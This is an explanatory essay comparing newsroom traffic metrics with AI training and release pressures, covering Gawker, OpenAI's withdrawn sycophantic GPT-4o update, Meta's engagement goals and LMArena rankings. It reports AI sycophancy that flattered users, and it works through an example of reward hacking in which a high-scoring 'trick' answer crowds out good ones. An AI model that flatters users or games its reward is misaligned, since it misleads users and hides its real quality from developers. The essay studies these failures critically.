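Gawker's biggest hit of 2014, with more than 16 million views, was a compilation of people messing up the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt. Truthdig's *Gawker’s Founder Has Doubts About the Facebook Model of Journalism* quotes Nick Denton asking how such a story reflects on a brand at the end of the year, "and are you measuring that?"

In January 2015 Denton announced that a screen showing the best stories from across the company's sites would replace the traffic chart on the wall of the editorial floor. The new executive editor, Tommy Craggs, and a small group of senior editors known as the Politburo would choose the stories. The same group would set each site's bonus by judging its work, replacing the old bonus for unique visitors.

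Petre advised readers to take this with "a grain (if not a hunk) of salt". Denton had made a similar promise in 2012, when he wrote that cynical traffic-chasing was "bad for the soul" and that evaluations now took account of writers' reputations among their colleagues. But the company kept using individual traffic figures in personnel decisions and later put up the leaderboard.

The 2015 changes looked more substantial to Petre, but *A Moment of Convergence on Metrics?*, a fuller text of her conclusions published by the Tow Center, warns that they might not survive a serious drop in traffic. Gawker was still calculating what each writer cost per thousand visitors, and the leaderboard was still online, though it had been taken off the office wall. Craggs told Petre that he wasn't worried about traffic collapsing, partly because years of incentives had taught the writers to pursue popular stories.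 If he was right, the early months were weak evidence of how people write when editors' opinions determine the bonus.

Some site editors doubted that the Politburo could fairly judge subjects it knew little about. Craggs, who had run Gawker's sports site, replied that Facebook had in effect set their bonuses the year before. He asked whether they trusted Facebook more than him, and suspected some of them privately did.

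### What happened to the editors' authority

Craggs and the editor-in-chief of Gawker.com resigned in July 2015 after the company removed a post about the private life of a media executive who wasn't really a public figure. The post had appalled many readers and some of Gawker's own writers. Denton put the matter to the company's managing partners, who included the president of advertising and the chief operating officer, and a majority voted to remove it. *Gawker and Reddit are learning a similar lesson* (Ingram, 2015) quotes Craggs's complaint that the responsibility Denton had given the executive editor was "in fact meaningless".

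The editors' judgement had failed here. Craggs had the authority to stop the post, but he had helped to edit it, according to Poynter (2015). Denton called the post a misuse of editorial independence. Digiday's *Nick Denton addresses Gawker staff on why he pulled controversial post* reports that he also put the likely cost of leaving it up at seven figures. Since he had both an ethical and a financial reason to remove it, nobody can tell whether he would have overruled his editors for the ethical reason alone.

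Denton then strengthened the editor's formal protection. From late July, nobody could hire, fire or overrule the executive editor unless the founder and the president both agreed, and business executives could not take part, even as advisers. Poynter (2015) later called this significant because the president, Heather Dietrick, had voted against removing the post. But a staff statement published by The Desk, a news site, lists her among those who voted to remove it. If the statement is right, the new rule offered editors less protection than it seemed to.

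Commercial pressure was also growing. Gawker's audience in June was 7% larger than a year before, while Digiday put the growth of two rivals, Mashable and Business Insider, at more than 50%. By September Gawker's sites had 101.2 million unique visitors, 14% fewer than a year earlier. TheWrap's *Gawker Executive Editor Demands Writers Cut ‘Facebook Viral Garbage,’ Work Faster* prints the memo that Craggs's acting successor, John Cook, sent to the staff. Cook wrote that the company would once have treated such figures as "an abject editorial failure", but now rewarded work that uncovered or explained something true. He still didn't want viral filler, but he wanted staff to work faster, and complained that first posts went up at 9:40 a.m. and that two-hour posts took six hours to write.

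The preference for quality outlasted the first fall in traffic and the resignation of the editor who had introduced it, though some of the old pressure to post quickly came back. The fall isn't good evidence against the policy, because Cook thought competitors faced the same difficulties, and a scoop gave Gawker.com its best day ever that August.

### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

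In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users liked, although reviewers at the company had doubts about it. OpenAI published a post-mortem on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

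OpenAI builds an update of this kind from many small changes to training, which it tests separately before combining them. This update included the new reward for thumbs ratings, along with changes to the assistant's memory of earlier conversations and to how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Testing each change separately can easily miss such a problem. In the invented business-plan example, the flattering answer wins only when the developers both reward approval at 0.1 and halve the weight on helpfulness, so either change would pass if tested alone.

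Engineers built many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, later called HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they had it, according to four employees. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this check. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

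In its post-mortem, OpenAI describes the decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the test had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call. Model Behavior had therefore been consulted but had no veto. The word "only" also suggests that the testers had to make the case against launching, while the people who wanted to launch could rely on the good numbers and didn't have to explain why experienced testers disliked the model.

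The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about its absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

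The rollback restored a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Going further back would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people returned to a version with a milder form of the same fault. GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating.

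The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the cases, and interviews can't establish how many a less agreeable model would have prevented. But the cases do suggest that errors in a model's manner can have much more serious consequences than an embarrassing answer.

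### Where the accounts differ

| Question | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Did testers identify sycophancy? | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, though some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | Model Behavior objected to the excessive validation and opened a channel to discuss sycophancy |
| When did they try the model? | Lists hands-on checks before A/B tests | After HH had done best in the A/B tests |
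| What went wrong in training? | Several changes combined, including the thumbs reward | Too much weight on conversations that users liked |
| What did users get back? | A version with "more balanced responses" | A version that Altman had also called sycophantic |

The disagreement about the testers matters most, because it determines whether OpenAI missed a vague warning or overruled a clear one. Both accounts could be literally true if people discussed sycophancy on Slack and nobody entered it as a formal finding. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague, and staff who had objected had an interest in remembering it as clear. But three employees described the Slack channel, a detail they are unlikely to have invented, so the Times's version is probably closer to what the team thought at the time. In both accounts, testers had doubts, users reacted well, and the company followed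 the users' reactions.

### OpenAI's promises

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block it, on qualitative evidence if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good";
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- add tests for sycophancy, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly that models follow its published rules for their behaviour;
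- let volunteers try some models before release and comment on them;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI had also said, in its shorter first explanation, that it was exploring ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour.

OpenAI's promise to block launches goes well beyond consultation, but it falls short of a judgement veto because OpenAI doesn't say who can block a launch. "We commit to blocking launches" could mean that Model Behavior can stop a release, or that the executives who approved HH will listen more carefully next time. OpenAI also says it will weigh qualitative and quantitative signals together, so good user metrics could again outweigh qualitative concerns.

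### What OpenAI has done since

The release of GPT-5 counts in OpenAI's favour. Some users found it colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend, so OpenAI was evidently willing to make its default model less agreeable. But neither the Times's reporting nor OpenAI's post-mortem covers whether reviewers could have blocked GPT-5. By October 2025, the company was offering friendlier personalities and had set a new target for daily users.

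In April 2026, staff testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed its strange tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward signal that favoured such creatures, which the company removed only after GPT-5.5 had started training. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the model came out with an instruction never to mention goblins, trolls or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Patching the model instead of holding it back was sensible because the quirk was harmless, but that also makes the case a poor test of the promise.

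People's objections helped stop a product in March 2026, when OpenAI shelved a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations. Advisers had warned of unhealthy emotional attachment, and some employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission. Investors also objected that the feature risked the company's reputation for a small return, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that their objection may have been decisive. The system for keeping children out also misjudged about one user in ten. Because the project had all these problems, its cancellation doesn't show that the advisers or the staff could have stopped it alone.

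OpenAI has delayed models for other reasons. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the company postponed GPT-5.6 after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 it paused parts of its work on Astra over similar risks. The company can therefore accept a delay when the danger is a cyberattack. Holding back a model for being too eager to please, when users enjoy it, would be a different decision because the danger is less obvious and the drawback of delaying is more so.

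None of these cases shows OpenAI blocking a model with good user metrics because reviewers disliked its behaviour. It may have done so privately, and companies rarely announce the models they reject. OpenAI could show whether it has by publishing, for each release, how many candidate models its reviewers objected to and what it did in response.

### The case against trusting reviewers

For generations, newspaper editors had the last word and knew little about their readers. Petre cites earlier studies that found print journalists took little interest in audience research and often judged a story's relevance by imagining a typical reader, usually a member of their own family. At The New York Times, some reporters half-believed that everyone who bought the paper read their article. Lewis DVorkin, the chief product officer of Forbes, defended paying contributors by traffic, telling Digiday that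 "what the audience thinks and does matters" as well as the editor's opinion. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to go back to ignoring readers, but a person can consider the data and still overrule it, as Brown did in reading the software's recommendation before rejecting it.

Reviewers also have their own interests. An online editor at the Times told Petre that judgement is really all an editor has, so replacing it with metrics threatens the editor's livelihood. People in that position will be inclined to find fault with the numbers. Members of Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, which could have made them slow to notice when warmth became flattery. They noticed anyway, which makes their objection more convincing. Professional model designers also may not use an assistant the way the public does. OpenAI admitted that it had not paid much attention to the growing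 number of people who asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Hindsight may make reviewers look more reliable than they are. HH is famous because the testers were right about it, while a model they disliked that turned out well would never have made the news. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how often their objections are right, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

A veto can be useful even if most objections are wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate models are seriously sycophantic, and that reviewers object to 7 of those 10 and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 7 of their 25 objections, or 28%, are correct. Blocking all 25 models still makes sense if releasing a sycophantic model does more than about 2.6 times as much harm (18 divided by 7) as holding back a sound one.

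Now suppose that 90% of the sycophantic candidates do well in A/B tests, because users like flattery, and 60% of the sound ones do, regardless of what reviewers thought of them. Among the candidates that reviewers object to and users like, about 6.3 are sycophantic and 10.8 are sound, so the chance that the objection is correct rises from 28% to 37%. A model's popularity therefore makes reviewers more likely to be right when they complain that it is too eager to please. OpenAI treated HH's popularity as a reason to set the reviewers' doubts aside. That would have been reasonable if the reviewers had complained that the model misunderstood questions, since users would probably have disliked that too.

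### When a veto can work

The authority to overrule a metric matters most when using it could lose the company a lot. Brown risked a few clicks, and nobody tried to stop him. Craggs had a title, a committee and control over bonuses, but the managing partners could still overrule him when a post threatened the company's advertising income. Model Behavior couldn't stop a release at all. A company that wants a real veto should therefore decide in advance who may override it, and choose someone whose own success doesn't depend on the metric.

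Reviewers need to see a model before the company becomes attached to it. If the Times has the order right, the Model Behavior team objected to a version that had already beaten the others in an A/B test with real users, when it was hard to ask colleagues to start again. An objection before the test would have been easier to act on. OpenAI also had no public deadline to meet, because it had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

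When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. HH's testers had only an impression to set against its supporters' data, so any rule that required the same form of evidence from both sides would have favoured the supporters. Reviewers can still give reasons without numbers. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and a tester could have pointed to the rule and to three conversations that broke it. Gawker had no such written rules in 2015. Its editors had a mandate to publish stories that inspired pride, and Denton called for written standards only after the July dispute.

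The value of a veto also depends on the version it leaves in place. If Model Behavior had blocked HH, users would have stayed on GG. Because each update combines many changes, blocking an update for its personality also delays any improvements in maths or coding, which gives everyone who worked on those improvements a reason to resist. Releasing personality changes separately would make a veto easier to use.

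A company could write these conditions into a release rule. Any of several named reviewers could pause a launch for two weeks by describing the behaviour they dislike and attaching example conversations. During the pause, the launch team would have to show that the behaviour is rare or that the published rules allow it, and good A/B results would not count as an answer to a complaint about flattery. The company would also record how each objection turned out, so that it could learn whose judgement to trust. For HH, the team might have spent the two weeks asking several versions of ChatGPT to assess the same bad business plans. Including GG and the version before it would probably have shown that GG was too flattering as well.

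## Revenue, growth targets and public rankings

A rule that lets reviewers pause a launch is easy for a company to keep until they pause a version that would have brought in more users. Keeping the rule then means giving up income or a place in a ranking, and there is a good argument that most companies will give up the rule instead. The loss from keeping it appears in this quarter's figures, while the harm from breaking it appears late, if anyone measures it at all, and falls partly on people who aren't customers. The executives who can override the rule usually answer for growth, and a competitor without such a rule can take the users that a more careful company loses. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the company is like a worker who earns a bonus for the measured task, as when a publisher stops basing reporters' pay on traffic but still depends on advertising that pays by the view.

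The argument assumes that gaming a metric stays profitable for as long as the owners care about, which is not always true. Google cut the ads in its mobile search by about half after finding that poor ads led people to stop clicking on ads, so showing fewer ads was in its commercial interest. The pressure to game a metric should be strongest where doing so costs the company nothing, or where the cost comes years later.

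### Advertisers and subscribers

Suppose a news site earns $10 from advertisers for every thousand views. A celebrity story with 50,000 views brings in $500, and an investigation with 5,000 views brings in $50. Now suppose the site relies on subscriptions at $10 a month instead. If the investigation persuades 15 people to subscribe for a year and the celebrity story persuades one, the investigation brings in $1,800 and the celebrity story $120. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a publisher might change its targets when it moves from advertising to subscriptions.

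The French daily Le Monde cut its output while building up its digital subscriptions. Luc Bronner, then its editor, reported in January 2020 that it had published 25% fewer articles over two years, while the newsroom had grown to nearly 500 journalists. Online audience and paid circulation had each risen by 11%. Bronner made the cuts himself, so his account isn't independent, and the extra journalists could explain the growth as well as the cuts could. Still, Le Monde's experience shows that a newspaper can publish a quarter fewer articles without losing its readers.

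Publishers that depend on advertising have mostly moved the other way, or changed only when they ran short of money. Valnet started paying writers per click in 2026, and Reach turned towards subscriptions after its traffic collapsed. Pay per click helped the Kenyan site's finances even as its local coverage shrank, so its managers had no financial reason to stop. The New York Times is a less useful comparison than it looks, because a family controls the company through a special class of shares and can ignore a bad year more easily than most owners.

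Publishers that sell subscriptions also measure retention. In 2019 Northwestern University's Medill Spiegel Research Center studied subscribers to three American city newspapers and found that people who read regularly were the most likely to stay, while reading more stories or reading for longer mattered much less. A publisher that learns this will start counting the days on which subscribers visit. It can raise that count with better reporting, but also with a daily puzzle or a stream of alerts, and it can raise retention by making the subscription hard to cancel. To judge which article made someone subscribe, publishers often credit the one where the reader hit the paywall. An editor can then increase the number of subscriptions credited to stories by putting the paywall on ones that were going to be popular anyway.

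Subscriptions remove most of the reward for misleading headlines, since readers who feel cheated can leave, but not the reward for flattery that readers enjoy. People may keep paying for a newspaper because it tells them their side is right. This risk is less visible, and it matters more for AI.

### Time spent as a goal at Meta

Litigation in the United States over social media and young people has revealed documents that companies normally keep private. In June 2026, a federal judge summarised some of the evidence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Advertising supplied "substantially all" of Meta's revenue in 2024, and the company has to maintain or increase its number of users and their engagement to keep that revenue up. One employee had worried in writing that "driving sessions incentivizes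 us to make our product more addictive."

Meta set time spent as an explicit goal. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email, now a court exhibit, that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent". The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a campaign group's summary of court filings, attributes the same goal for 2017 to Mark Zuckerberg.

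In a deposition reported by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017. That date fits the News Feed's change to "meaningful social interactions". But when he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, the opposing lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury later "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 in 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), he answered that time spent is a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, and that he no longer wanted teams to have goals for it.

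A milestone can be a forecast instead of a target, so both accounts could be true. The difference may not matter much to an employee, because if executives expect 46 minutes and a safety change would lower the figure to 44, somebody will have to explain the gap either way.

Zuckerberg also defended the proxy, saying that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied. He then conceded that this could be true in general, but not of Meta's products. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same ambiguity in session length.

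The best-documented conflict between safety and growth concerns private accounts, which stop strangers from seeing what a teenager posts. According to The Tech Oversight Project, Meta's growth team had worked out by 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made their accounts private by default. The group says this was why Meta failed to protect minors, and that such defaults began to arrive only in 2024. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) dates them to 2021, when the company made new accounts private by default for Americans under 16 and sent those who already had accounts a notification encouraging them to switch. So Meta accepted some loss of growth about a year after the estimate, but it left existing accounts unchanged unless the teenager acted.

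The filings also describe a study in which people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. Meta halted the study and didn't publish the results. The finding isn't conclusive, because people who give up an app expecting to feel better may report that they do. Still, the study was an attempt to measure users' well-being directly, which a company must do to know whether its proxy is any good.

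### Evidence that the money pulls the other way

A Meta executive told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that Instagram doesn't optimise for time spent because that would make its advertising less lucrative, MLex (2026) reports. The argument is plausible, since advertisers want people who buy things and an hour of half-asleep scrolling may produce few sales. But Meta was the defendant and had an interest in making it.

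Better evidence comes from a 2023 Instagram presentation quoted in the federal court's order. In it, 56% of teenage users surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. The presentation called problematic use a driver of churn (the loss of users). If that is right, a company that cared only about keeping its users would have reason to reduce problematic use.

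The risk of losing users may not give the company enough reason to act, though. Some people who delete an app come back, and many who struggle with it never delete it. The company gains from their extra use every day until they leave. Churn is also a late warning, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues implies.

Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, which weakens the idea that the company pursued them for immediate income. Meta still had a commercial motive, because teenagers become adult users, and an internal document from 2024 called acquiring new teenage users "mission critical" to Instagram's success.

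### What the 2026 trials established

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and had harmed a young woman who began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Good Morning America reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, and that a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta the day before. The Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

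These verdicts establish less about metrics than the headlines suggested. On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors had to decide whether YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, whether that was a substantial factor in harming this plaintiff, and whether the company knew or should have known of the danger to minors. They did not have to decide whether a goal for time spent had caused the harmful design. The federal order is even weaker as a finding of fact, because a judge at that stage must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion.

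In August 2026, days after the federal trial opened, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) sets out the terms. Meta has to limit teenagers' daily time and night-time access, hide like counts from them by default, and offer them a chronological feed. The daily limit works like a guardrail on time spent, except that Meta can't quietly loosen it when quarterly results are poor. An independent auditor will have access to internal data and staff and can report directly to a committee of the states. But the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, and the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see the figures.

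About $5 billion of the money, along with tighter limits, depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent obligations. The condition of industry-wide adoption can lapse if a similar new app attracts at least five million teenagers who spend half an hour a day on it for four months in a row. Meta wrote to its rivals that "we cannot do it alone." A company has an obvious interest in tying its competitors to its own restrictions, but the clause also supports the argument about competition, because Meta's lawyers negotiated as though teenagers who reached a limit on Instagram would switch to another app.

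Meta's settlement payments are a weak deterrent by themselves. Fortune's *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) estimates that they come to about 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the ten-year payment period. The settlement's design terms matter more, but nobody yet knows how well they work.

### OpenAI's growth targets

OpenAI adopted these metrics late. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, because researchers judged their work by how impressive it was and didn't see why it mattered whether people used it. Within about two years, OpenAI was using return rates to help decide which version of GPT-4o to release.

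In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the announcement to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It is the clearest evidence from any AI company that a growth target and a safety improvement conflicted, but it doesn't show that anyone made the model less safe to meet the target.

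On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google's Gemini assistant had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI delays advertising to combat Google’s AI competition*. The first reports of the memo, including Newsday's, mentioned speed, reliability and personalisation, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) added that it didn't specify which fixes should come first. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the memo had also called for "better use of user signals". If so, OpenAI was again looking to users' reactions for growth, seven months after withdrawing a model it had trained partly on thumbs ratings. The phrase could also cover harmless uses, such as finding out which answers people complain about. The outcome depends on whether OpenAI used the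 signals as a training reward or only to identify faults to fix.

As part of the code red, Altman told staff to postpone work on advertising, so OpenAI gave up short-term revenue to protect its number of users. This was hardly a commercial sacrifice, because its investors are paying for that number of users, but it means that growth and revenue can be separate pressures.

OpenAI missed at least one of its targets. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, a number the company had hoped to reach by the end of 2025.

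OpenAI tells critics that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This is Zuckerberg's argument about value, and it is partly right, since many people return to ChatGPT because it fixed their code. But in OpenAI's own study with MIT researchers, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Even so, OpenAI can't treat a rising return rate as rising benefit without checking who is returning.

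### Advertising, and what the companies say they optimise for

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, on the free version and the cheapest subscription. The principles it had published the month before said that advertisers would not influence answers and that the company did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* added that monetisation which doesn't add value "does not belong", and reported record numbers of daily and weekly users.

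Anthropic took the opposite position that February and said Claude would stay free of advertising. It argued that ads would give it a reason to maximise how long people talk to Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. It promised to explain its reasons if it later changed this policy.

How a company charges changes its incentives. When a subscriber on a flat fee sends another hundred messages, the company uses more computing power but earns nothing extra. If the company sells advertising, some of those messages can earn money. A business customer who pays by the amount of text the model produces brings in more revenue when the answers are longer. Anthropic sells access to its models this way as well as by subscription, so it has no advertising incentive but has others. A flat fee also rewards whatever makes subscribers renew, which,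 based on the evidence from Cheng and colleagues, could include agreeing with subscribers when they are wrong.

OpenAI's promise about time spent is also narrower than it sounds. A goal of 5% more daily users is about how many people come each day, not how long they stay, so a company could keep the promise and still push hard for return visits. Meta moved from time spent to other engagement metrics after 2017, and its trouble with angry comments followed. Outsiders can't check either company's statement because neither publishes the weights in its training or the results it uses to decide what to release. An auditor with the kind of access Meta has now conceded could check both.

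### How votes become a ranking

Public rankings run by other organizations can also put pressure on laboratories. LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer and then learns which models wrote them. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use, on a different scale. If one model scores 100 points higher than another, users are expected to prefer it about 64% of the time. Laboratories have advertised their rankings, and a high ranking can bring customers and investors.

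*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, audited a sample of these contests. It found that LMArena let some developers test several private versions of a model at once without publishing them all. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. On 4 March 2025, models from OpenAI and xAI both reached first place within the same day, and the paper uses simulations to show that private testing could produce such rapid changes. The link between private testing and that day's changes is an inference, since two strong models can also be released at about the same time.

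The advantage from private testing comes partly from luck and partly from real differences in what users like. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high by luck alone, enough to suggest that users prefer that version 53% of the time when the true figure is 50%. New votes after release will remove this error. Now suppose the versions also differ in how much users like them, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner will then appear about 28 points above average, and about 14 of those points will remain however many new votes come in. Those 14 points reflect a real preference, but the votes don't measure whether the version is more useful or only more charming.

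LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many as it liked, and that companies that submitted fewer weren't treated unfairly. This response addresses the complaint about secrecy better than the one about gaming. If every laboratory tested 27 versions, the contest would be fair, but the winners would still be the versions that people liked best on a quick reading.

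In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in LMArena's public ranking, where it took second place. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected. It then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, and tightened its rules.

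LMArena has since made style correction the default, adjusting scores for an answer's length and for formatting such as headings and bold type. This should make padding help scores less, but it doesn't penalize a short, plainly formatted answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. LMArena has also become a business that sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are now its customers.

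## Whether lessons about people apply to models

Capped bonuses, restricted dashboards and editors' vetoes all began as ways of managing people. An AI company that borrows them is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. Gaming grows when somebody puts strong pressure on a measure that only partly tracks the goal.
2. Certain practices reduced gaming in newsrooms and on platforms.
3. AI companies put the same kind of pressure on models through training, and on staff through release targets.
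4. Those practices should therefore help AI companies.

Even if the first three claims are true, the fourth follows only if the practices worked for reasons that also apply to models. A rule that restrained reporters because they wanted their colleagues' respect would not restrain a model, which doesn't have that motive.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) made an early case for applying lessons about people to models. They compared the reward that developers give a model to an employment contract, since nobody can write either to cover every situation. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, they argued that developers should sometimes reward an easily measured result less than they could. For example, developers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but not for letting other drivers merge, so a strong reward for speed may produce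 a car that never gives way.

Others have disagreed about how far comparisons between people and AI hold. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that fears of AI systems seizing control don't fit what economists know about agents who fail the people they work for. Carlier and Davidson (2020) replied in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that the existing economic models are brittle and that AIs will probably be very different from human agents, though economists could build new models for them. Hanson answered that critics can object to any theory's assumptions in the same way, and that people who think AI is radically different should have to show it.

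They were arguing about catastrophe, and a company deciding how much weight to give thumbs ratings needs much less from the theory, but the worry about brittle assumptions still applies. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a flat wage assumes that a worker will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a flat wage, because if every answer gets the same reward, training has no direction in which to change the model. Developers who stop rewarding approval therefore rely on their other rewards and on the model's existing behavior.

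### How much pressure is too much

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research on the first premise. It says that the gap between a measure and the goal widens under pressure, and that this is a property of the measure, not of anyone's intent. That strengthens the case for applying lessons about people to models, because a model can develop the same problem without having a reporter's motives.

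*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how the problem starts. A model can give three answers to a question, and each answer's score is 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times its irrelevant appeal.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
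| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score looks sound at first because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the trick rarely comes up. Suppose developers draw four answers at a time, keep the highest-scoring one, train the model to copy the kept answers exactly, and repeat the process.

| Rounds of training | Trick answers | Average score | Average true quality |
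|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The first round helps, because good answers replace mediocre ones. Every later round does harm, but the score keeps rising, so developers who watched only the score would not know when to stop. Real training is slower and usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which is one way of stopping early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, which it calls Goldilocks' law: however little developers can specify about the true goal, some imperfect measure will still bring an improvement if they limit the optimisation enough.

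More pressure doesn't always lead to harm, though. Besides the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign form, in which optimisation stays useful because exceptionally good outcomes are more common than exceptionally large errors in the measure. The first premise is therefore a good warning but doesn't always hold, and a company has to find out which form it faces.

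### Did the practices work in the first place?

The second premise is weaker, at least for newsrooms. The New York Times is the best-documented case of restraint, but Petre notes that its 164-year history, prestige and majority ownership by one family had long protected the newsroom from commercial pressure. There may therefore have been little gaming to prevent by hiding the dashboard. Publishers with this kind of protection are also the most likely to try restraint.

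Nobody measured the gaming, either, so Petre's interviews can't show how many bad stories the policy stopped.

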